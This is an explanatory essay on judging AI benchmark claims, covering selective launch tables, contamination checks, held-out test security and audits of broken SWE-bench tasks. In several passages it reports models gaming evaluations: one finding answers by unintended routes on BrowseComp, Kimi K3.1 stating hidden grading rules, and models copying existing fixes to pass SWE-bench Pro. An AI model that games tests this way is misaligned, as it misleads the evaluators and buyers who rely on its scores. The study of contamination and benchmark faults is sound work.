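In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the arena, which puzzled users who didn't find the model that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that users couldn't get. This is worse than a lucky score, because the rating was for a different model.

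Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark as an admission of manipulation. If LeCun is right, a column of Llama 4 scores combined the strengths of several models, and no single model could have produced it. The quoted remark fits what happened in the arena, but it doesn't identify the benchmarks or the models, so it is hard to tell how much the scores gained.

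The arena is now called Arena. Its policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several variants privately, with no fixed limit. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap, for example three at a time, and for permanent publication of every result, but Arena has adopted neither.

Other parts of the policy do respond to the criticism. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, compared with 47 on the official list. A company that makes a new model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the planned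 release, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. If this rule had been in force and applied to Maverick, Meta could not have kept second place with a version users couldn't get.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A developer can also leave out facts about the test itself. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it cited the model's score on FrontierMath, a new set of very hard mathematics problems, as evidence of a breakthrough. Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write the problems. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the work and that the two organizations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to much of the problem set and had promised only verbally not to train on it.

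OpenAI's score was about 25%, but when Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it measured about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two organizations used different amounts of computation and different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI invented its result or trained on the problems. But a customer who read the announcement would have expected a score more than twice as high as the one Epoch AI found. Branford and Kraft argue that the arrangement undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing. Readers could at least have been more cautious if OpenAI had disclosed the funding and access along with the score.

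### Missing rivals in September 2026

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 the day before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. In *Muse Spark 1.3*, Meta reports that its model scored 75.4% on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1 at max effort, 1.3 points above the 74.1% that OpenAI reported for Astra. OpenAI's table has no Muse Spark column, so Astra appears to lead that row. If the table included Meta's score, Astra would come second in that row and lead only two of the six coding rows.

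OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for the omission. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that the max version had not yet been released, and TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* adds that Meta was holding it back for extra safety testing. OpenAI would have had to copy a rival's day-old score for a model that customers couldn't use. The difference between the scores is also less than two of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The omission therefore hides little about coding ability, but it does matter to any claim to have the top score.

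Meta made similar choices. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but not with any Claude Fable model, even though Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 66. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 that companies could use scored 61, according to TechRepublic. Meta also tested the new model at max effort but its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.2, at the lower xhigh setting. The new model scored 20.4 points higher on DeepSWE, but the extra effort may explain some of that gain. To its credit, Meta published several comparisons that Muse Spark 1.3 lost, including one on Meta's own internal instruction-following test, where both rivals scored higher.

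Comparing one launch with the next can reveal a dropped benchmark. OpenAI featured GDPval prominently in the GPT-5.2 launch in December 2025, but the September table has no row for it. Astra had rated below Sol on GDPval-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis. Astra might have done better on OpenAI's own version. OpenAI may also have already been replacing the test, since it reported results on GDPval v2 in November. The table includes no explanation, so a reader who hadn't seen the earlier launch wouldn't know anything was missing.

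Some comparisons include only the developer's previous model and leave out rivals. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking correctly interpreted 88.7% of the charts in CharXiv Reasoning, an improvement of more than 8% over GPT-5.1 Thinking. This shows that OpenAI had made progress, but not whether its model read charts better than Gemini or Claude. Kahn's account of the launch includes Claude and Gemini scores on GDPval, so OpenAI did not leave rivals out of every comparison. To support a claim of leadership, a developer needs to compare its model with rivals on each skill.

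### Benchmarks nobody else can run

OpenAI describes nine of the 40 rows in the Astra table as internal. They cover design, data science, database migration, medicinal chemistry, recent software vulnerabilities and several kinds of misbehavior. Astra has the best score in all nine, but only four include a score for any rival. Astra's five losses are all in the other 31 rows.

Without those four comparisons, Astra's record against rivals falls from 21 wins and five losses to 17 and five, which still favors Astra but is weaker evidence. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one table in 60, compared with one in 400 for the full record.

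A developer may have good reasons to write its own test. It can keep the tasks private, match them to its customers' work and add harder ones when needed. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues note that Anthropic built BioMysteryBench to test its own models and featured it in a launch. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or rerun such a test, and the developer may have used it to guide its model's development. If so, the developer would have fixed weaknesses the test exposed, while rivals would have had no chance to do the same.

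In November, OpenAI again compared new models with its own earlier ones. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2 while using 22% fewer output tokens. On LifeVal, OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost.

### Charts of score against cost

OpenAI's cost charts for GPT-6.2 are selective in a more useful way, because buyers care about price. The newsletter thezvi calls the charts somewhat selected. It considers the first the most extreme because it includes the cost of Fable 5.2 at max effort, which adds only three points over xhigh on the Intelligence Index.

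The headline cost ratio also depends on the benchmark. OpenAI put Astra's cost at about 5% of Fable 5.2's on Agents' Last Exam but at about a sixth on Harvey LAB-AA, the legal test. OpenAI chose both tests for the same launch, and the ratios differ about threefold.

The charts may be selective, but OpenAI's cost advantage also appears in an independent check that uses tests OpenAI didn't choose. A model is on the cost frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models occupy most of that frontier on the Intelligence Index, and that Anthropic and Meta are the only other companies on the frontier. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task.

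### Ordinary reasons for a blank cell

Developers leave out many scores for reasons other than hiding a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists what "not reported" can mean: the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have considered it irrelevant. Public records usually don't show which explanation applies, and Agarwal and Jain warn against treating a missing score as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

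A developer may leave out a benchmark for the innocent reason that it is saturated, meaning the best models all score near the top and another high score adds little information. Agarwal and Jain found no reported scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500, for the frontier models they surveyed. The Indian model Sarvam-105B reports 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. Those scores don't show that it leads GPT-5.6 at mathematics, and on the harder GPQA Diamond it scores 78.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.1%.

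Testing can also be expensive. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, and mention a leaderboard that cost $40,000 to run once on nine models and nine benchmarks. Cost is a good reason for a university to skip a test but a weaker one for OpenAI, which spends far more on developing a model, although running every rival at every effort setting would still be expensive.

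OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because of refusals. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also missing from those rows, but refusals don't explain their absence, and OpenAI's footnote mentions only the Fable models.

Timing is a good explanation for Muse Spark's absence, but it doesn't work for every new model. Claude Fable 5.1 was only days old when OpenAI launched Astra, yet OpenAI had already tested it on HealthBench Professional and an internal database migration test. A lack of time or access also can't explain why the table has no score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Astra trails by the most. OpenAI may not have run the test with that configuration, but readers can't know without an explanation.

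If an important score is missing, a reader can look for it on the rival's launch page or an independent leaderboard. A missing score that would have changed who led matters more than one on a benchmark where the developer already trails.

### Evaluation cards and choices fixed in advance

One proposed remedy is a standard record for every score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. The tool traces each score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, the collection that published the result, the benchmark itself, the subset of tasks, and the scoring rule. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH" then becomes a statement of its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. The tool also flags missing settings, incomplete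 documentation, scores from a single party, and results that may not be comparable.

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely compare two sources. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

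These figures cover only what the tool's databases captured, so they may miss settings that a developer published elsewhere. Still, they suggest that developers rarely provide this information in a form that others can easily use. The tool fills in cards from existing sources because earlier documentation schemes, which relied on developers to complete forms, never caught on widely. It can therefore spread without developers' help, so the number of cards wouldn't show whether developers had changed their habits.

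Some developers publish more detail. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has one appendix on test configurations and another on sample sizes and confidence intervals. OpenAI's Astra table has no equivalent for its 40 rows, although the footnotes cover some of the settings.

An evaluation card can't show a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. To make such omissions visible, the developer would have to commit to its choices before seeing the results. It could publish a list of benchmarks, versions, rivals, effort settings and numbers of attempts, then report every result on the list. It could still add tests later if it labeled them as additions. Reuel and colleagues leave such commitments to separate registration systems, because a card records only what someone has published.

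If a company committed to a fixed list of benchmarks a year ahead, it would end up reporting some useless scores, because benchmarks saturate quickly and new ones appear between launches. Fixing the list a few weeks before launch would avoid most of that problem. The list would have to cover every version of the model the company was considering, or the company could still test many versions and report the one with the luckiest scores.

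OpenAI's list of benchmarks changed between its last two major launches, which were less than three months apart. Of the nine benchmarks that thezvi lists from the GPT-6.2 charts, six also appear in some form in the September table for GPT-6 Astra, but GDPval v2, Harvey LAB-AA and the Vals Science Index don't. Among the six, FrontierCode moved from version 1.1 to 2.0 between the launches, and the Intelligence Index moved from 4.1.1 to 5.0.1.

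## Find out whether the model had seen the questions

Even if a developer publishes every score it measured, the scores may be too high because the model had already seen the questions. Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test. A contaminated score may reflect ability, memory or both, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle a new question.

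### How test questions reach a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Benchmark authors often put their tasks online, so exact copies can end up in the collection unintentionally. Answers can end up there too when people post their solutions.

Paraphrases and translations are harder to keep out of training data. A website may contain a benchmark's math problem with the names and numbers changed, or a Chinese version of an English question. A filter that searches for the original wording will miss both, but the model can still learn the solution from them.

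After pretraining comes post-training, in which the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good results. A developer can choose tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without using any task from it. Branford and Kraft report a widespread suspicion that developers do this for the coding benchmark SWE-bench, and they compare the effect to memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of recent models from Chinese developers, calls this practice benchmaxxing and uses benchleaking only for cases where the test's own examples enter training. Buyers gain nothing from memorized answers, but practice on similar tasks can teach the model a real skill, which helps a customer whose work resembles the test. The score will still overstate the model's ability at other work.

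Claude Opus 5 may have trained on similar games before its record score on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same genre, though no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

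If a model can search the web, it may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web research test, because this had happened. According to the change log of the model's system card, Anthropic improved how it checked the runs and found more cases of the model reaching an answer by an unintended route. It flagged 11 questions in a configuration where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the model answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

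That correction is small, but it is about a third of GPT-6 Astra's 0.7-point lead over Opus 5 on the same test. A developer that doesn't check its runs for leaks could easily gain that much without knowing it.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the test questions in the training data. A common rule counts a match when the two texts share 13 consecutive words or word pieces. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) applied this rule to a sample of 55 billion word pieces from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Only 2% to 3% of the test items had a match. Most matches came from the benchmark's source pages, such as WikiHow articles, not from answer keys.

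A match therefore doesn't prove that the model saw the question with its answer. The search can also fail to find questions the model did see, because it misses paraphrases and translations and may cover only part of the training data. Outsiders usually can't search a frontier model's training data because developers keep it secret.

The same paper also used release dates to check for leaks. If copies of a benchmark spread after its publication, versions of a model with later training data should assign higher probabilities to the correct answers than earlier versions. Models also improve for other reasons, so the paper compared benchmarks with different release dates. It found no improvement that began with a benchmark's release. This is reasonable evidence that leaks did not account for the results of the small model studied, but the paper says that its yearly samples were too sparse to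 rule out leaks and that other models might have been trained on different data.

### Getting the model to recite the test

A tester without access to the training data can look for signs in the model's output that it was trained on the questions. One method is to give the model the first half of a question and check whether it writes the second half word for word. This can mislead, because the first half often makes the rest easy to guess. Another method is to measure how much probability the model assigns to the test's text, but ordinary, simple sentences get high probability even when they weren't in the training data.

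*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version. The tester gives the model a few solved examples and one new question, then lets it keep writing after it answers. A leak counts only if the model then writes out a different test question that was not in its input, along with any answer options and the reference answer. The study covered 20 benchmarks and four base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained).

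Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, the older coding test, and then wrote out the next four problems in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". Over many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of the grade-school math test GSM8K and 34.6% of the main set of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

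A model that recites a test in order, misspelling included, has almost certainly had that test in its training data. But a model that doesn't recite a test may still have learned the answers. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests, presumably because its reference solutions differ and the rule demands an exact match. The method can also flag questions a model hasn't seen. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce one from the other. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't run this check on Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

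For models that work on long tasks, testers can instead look for knowledge of hidden grading rules. Terminal-Bench grades an agent's work with test programs that the agent doesn't see. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, stated grading rules absent from its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a variant called Kimi K3.1 Pro. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on nine of them, and the older Kimi K3 did so on one. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.02, depending on whether K3's one task was among the nine. When the testers asked each model to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro added hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six.

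An AI judge made these counts, and a model may be able to guess some of the rules. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but a model could know the usual ranges of a choir from music textbooks. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in a further experiment. They edited the task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the old rule.

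### Rewritten and new questions

Testers can also write new questions that resemble the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K, and took a lower score on the new problems as a sign that a model had learned the old ones. This method doesn't require access to the training data, and it can detect paraphrases and narrow practice as well as exact copies. However, a model may also score lower simply because the new questions are harder.

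MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), reduces this problem by changing existing tasks slightly instead of replacing them. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. One change, for example, is to require lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two models on both versions with the same harness:

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
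| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

A rule about filenames hardly makes a programming task harder, so drops of this size suggest that the models had learned habits specific to DeepSWE. Added difficulty may still explain some of the drop, because each new requirement is another way to fail. Kimi's lead changed much less than the two models' scores did, falling from 8.0 points on the original tasks to 5.5 on the modified ones.

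Contamination distorts a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. If every developer's training data contains the same leaked test, all the scores in a launch table may be too high while the margins between them stay roughly right. A claim to have reached a certain level, such as solving a benchmark completely, is more vulnerable to contamination than a claim to lead.

### How many points contamination adds

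Researchers can measure the effect directly by training a model themselves. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added benchmark questions and their answers to a model's training data, repeating some groups of questions more often than others. The benefit grew with the number of repetitions and could fade as training continued on other text. But even after further training on five times the amount of text usually considered optimal for its size, the model still had a statistically significant advantage on questions it had seen 144 times.

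This suggests that a single copy of a test, early in pretraining, may do little to a final score, while many copies or late exposure are more serious. But after the further training, the effect was also significant for the questions with the fewest repetitions and not for those in between, which doesn't fit this pattern. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may have differed from the start, a problem that also affects comparisons of old and new tests.

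For finished models, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an Anti-Hack score, which counts every question the model could recite as wrong and leaves the total number of questions unchanged. These are the averages over the 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Developer | Original | Anti-Hack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
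| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The drop doesn't measure how much contamination raised its score, because a model might have solved a question even if it hadn't seen it before. Opus 4.6 still answered eight of its 11 flagged BrowseComp questions after Anthropic removed the leaks. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7% under the Anti-Hack rule, but the remaining 3.7% represents all six of the problems it never recited.

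GSM8K allows a rougher but more realistic estimate. ERNIE scored 91.2% on it, or 17.2% when the problems it recited were counted as wrong. It recited 80.1% of the problems, so it must have solved about 92% of those and about 86% of the rest. If its score on the rest reflects its real ability, contamination added about 5 points to its GSM8K score, not the full 74-point difference. The 5-point estimate may be too low, because a model that recites most of a test in order has probably seen the remainder too. The true figure lies between 5 and 74 points, and comparing ERNIE's GSM8K score with its score on newly written problems would narrow the range.

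### ExploitBench before and after

OpenAI faced this question with its own flagship model on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software vulnerability and tests whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark was new in spring 2026, when Anthropic worked with its creators to test Claude Mythos Preview, but its vulnerabilities were older. Researchers often publish analyses of such flaws once the software's maintainers have fixed them, so a model's training data could have included an analysis of a flaw even if it didn't include the benchmark.

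OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built the summer version of the test "due to contamination concerns" after Astra got a perfect score on the original. All 20 of its vulnerabilities are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 73.0 |
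| GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer limits | – | 11.5% | 67.0 |

Memory may not account for all of Astra's 61-point drop, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit than the old ones. OpenAI warns in a footnote that some may be impossible to exploit, since a flaw doesn't always let an attacker run code under the conditions of the test. Astra's 39.0% is equivalent to exploiting 7.8 of the 20 vulnerabilities. If only eight can be exploited, Astra did almost as well as any model could. Impossible tasks would then explain nearly the whole drop, but they would explain none of it if all 20 can be exploited. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many can be.

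The turn limit and chance also affect the score. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 39% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

A tester could separate difficulty from contamination with a third model whose training ended before anyone had published the older vulnerabilities. Both versions would be new to it, so its drop would measure the difference in difficulty alone. The effect of contamination on Astra would then be roughly

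$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}})$$

where $A$ is Astra's score and $C$ is the score of the clean model. If the clean model scored 50% on the old set and 10% on the new one, difficulty would account for 40 of Astra's 61 points and leave 21 for contamination. (The estimate would be rough, because a score can't go above 100% and Astra might have solved harder tasks had there been any.) OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison. It may be hard to arrange, because a model old enough to be clean would probably score close to zero on both sets.

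Recent dates don't guarantee that Astra hadn't seen the 20 vulnerabilities in the new set either, because OpenAI was still training the model over the summer. Astra may well not have seen any of them, since late training often consists of tasks in a controlled setting instead of fresh text from the web.

Even so, Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the original to 33.5 on the new version, or to 27.5 if Sol's better run is used. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have learned about from a published report. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking ability, also found Astra ahead. Its challenges set goals on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or predefined path to a solution. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%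 and 17% for Sol. Neither solved any at the highest level.

The new version undermines the perfect score. OpenAI says on its launch page that Astra "saturates" ExploitBench, which is accurate for the original set. But a reader who took this to mean that Astra can exploit nearly any known flaw would be badly wrong.

### Private tasks and who gets to see them

To test a model that runs on a developer's computers, the owner of a held-out set has to send the tasks there. ARC Prize therefore calls the tasks it uses for frontier models semi-private. It requires every developer to agree to zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no copy of the prompts or answers. It also keeps web search off, since a search query could reveal part of a task. It still expects some leakage over time, and it plans to replace each ARC-AGI test with a new version roughly once a year.

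A second, fully private set is safer because only a few trusted people have access to it. ARC Prize uses it for a competition in which teams hand over their programs instead of receiving the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams entered in 2025, and the best program scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. To be tested the same way, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give ARC Prize a copy of its model, which neither is likely to do.

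ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so models should do better on them. If the gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that many models score much lower on the semi-private tasks and gives contamination of the public ones as the likely reason. But ARC Prize describes the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as easier, so some gap would exist even without contamination. The two sets of ARC-AGI-2 are closely matched, and ARC Prize treats a difference of more than 3 points between them as a warning. The method stops working once models approach 100% on both sets, because the gap then closes even if nothing has leaked.

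Keeping the questions private also doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on similar tasks. If Anthropic trained Opus 5 on puzzle games of the same genre, that could have raised its ARC-AGI-3 score even if the model had never seen any of the semi-private games.

### ARC Prize and Anthropic's retention rule

The arrangement with developers broke down in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. The change took effect the day it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on safety grounds, because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations,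 and Anthropic deletes them after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 under these terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

Anthropic says it keeps prompts for 30 days only for safety monitoring, and keeping them doesn't mean training on them. The objection is that a benchmark's owner can't check what happens to the tasks or take them back. The risk seems small for abstract puzzles. The owner of a private test in hacking or biology has more reason to worry, because Anthropic's safety systems are likely to flag those prompts. Anthropic may then keep them longer, and its reviewers may read them.

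The refusal didn't last. In July ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on semi-private tasks, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and by September OpenAI's launch table listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The same scores appear in ARC Prize's *Results*, which in November also listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. Yet in August Anthropic's support page *Covered Models* still ruled out zero data retention for the models the rule covered.

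ARC Prize lists the scores but not the terms on which it ran the tests. Anthropic may have made an exception for ARC Prize, or ARC Prize may have decided to accept the risk. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have scores on the two older tests but none on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps because ARC Prize at first exposed only the tasks it had less reason to protect. But Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either, so the gaps may have a more ordinary cause, such as a lack of time.

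Even if the ARC-AGI-3 tasks stay secret, they may stop being useful for comparing leading models because the top scores are so close together. Opus 5 held the record in July with 30.2%, but by November OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%, probably with their own memory features turned on.

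## Check the tasks and the grading for faults

A test kept secret to prevent leaks can still contain mistakes. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test about images, shows a fresco by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building he made it for. The answer key lists "royal palace". Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, point out that he painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that recognizes the fresco gets no credit.

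Some tasks leave out information the model needs. In Terminal-Bench 2, one task is to set up an emulated computer so that another program can send it keystrokes. The grader looks for the connection at one file path, which the instructions never mention. Other graders are too lenient. A task in Toolathlon, a test of tool use, requires the names of three researchers, but the grader checks for only two.

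A simple formula shows what grading errors do to a score. Suppose a model truly solves a share $p$ of the tasks. If the grader rejects a share $r$ of correct solutions and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones, the reported score is

$$S = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.05$, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 65%. A true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.5, because the formula multiplies every gap by $1-r-a$. The better model still leads if the error rates are the same for both models, but the ranking becomes unreliable when the errors favor one of them.

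### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code as it was before a programmer fixed the bug, and has to write a fix. The grader runs tests that are hidden from the model. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. Most of the problems come from the tests for the bug, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every correct one.

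In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Progress had slowed by February 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

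They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a fix for three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

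The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to that ceiling. The audit was also unlikely to find lenient tests, since o3 would usually have passed those tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

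Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't clearly specify. It had apparently learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to send questions about the tasks to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word.

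Contamination distorts scores most when tasks are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that memorized the original fix can pass, while an equally skilled model that wasn't trained on it will probably fail. When scores are close to the maximum, a gain of a few points may therefore reflect memory more than programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

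### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and more realistic. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed,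 so the true number could be higher.

As before, some tests were too strict and others checked for things the instructions didn't mention. OpenAI also found instructions that contradicted the tests. In one task, the instructions show examples with one space at the start of a line, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

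### What a score of 80% can mean

A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agent review's count, it must have passed at least 56.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model's real success rate on the sound ones depends on how often it passes the rest:

| Share of broken tasks passed | Success rate on sound tasks |
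|---|---|
| 100% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 34% | 100% |

A model that passed fewer than 34% of the broken tasks couldn't have scored 80.3%. If the tests were mainly too lenient, the first row would be the most realistic, and the score would overstate the model's ability. If the tests mainly rejected correct work, the true success rate would be nearer the bottom of the table.

Lenient tests are the smaller part of the problem, affecting about 69 tasks by the engineers' count. Even if the model passed all 69 and every sound task, it would still need 36 passes from the other 180 broken tasks, where the tests are too strict or the instructions are incomplete or misleading. This split is rough because some tasks have several faults. A model can sometimes pass such a task fairly, by guessing a name that fits the project's conventions. It can also pass by reproducing a memorized fix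 or copying the original. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June because some models copied existing solutions.

Much of the rise from 23.3% can still be real progress, because a model that passed all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. Small leads near the top are harder to trust. If two models do equally well on the sound tasks, but one passes 60% of the broken ones and the other 30%, the first leads by 9 points overall.

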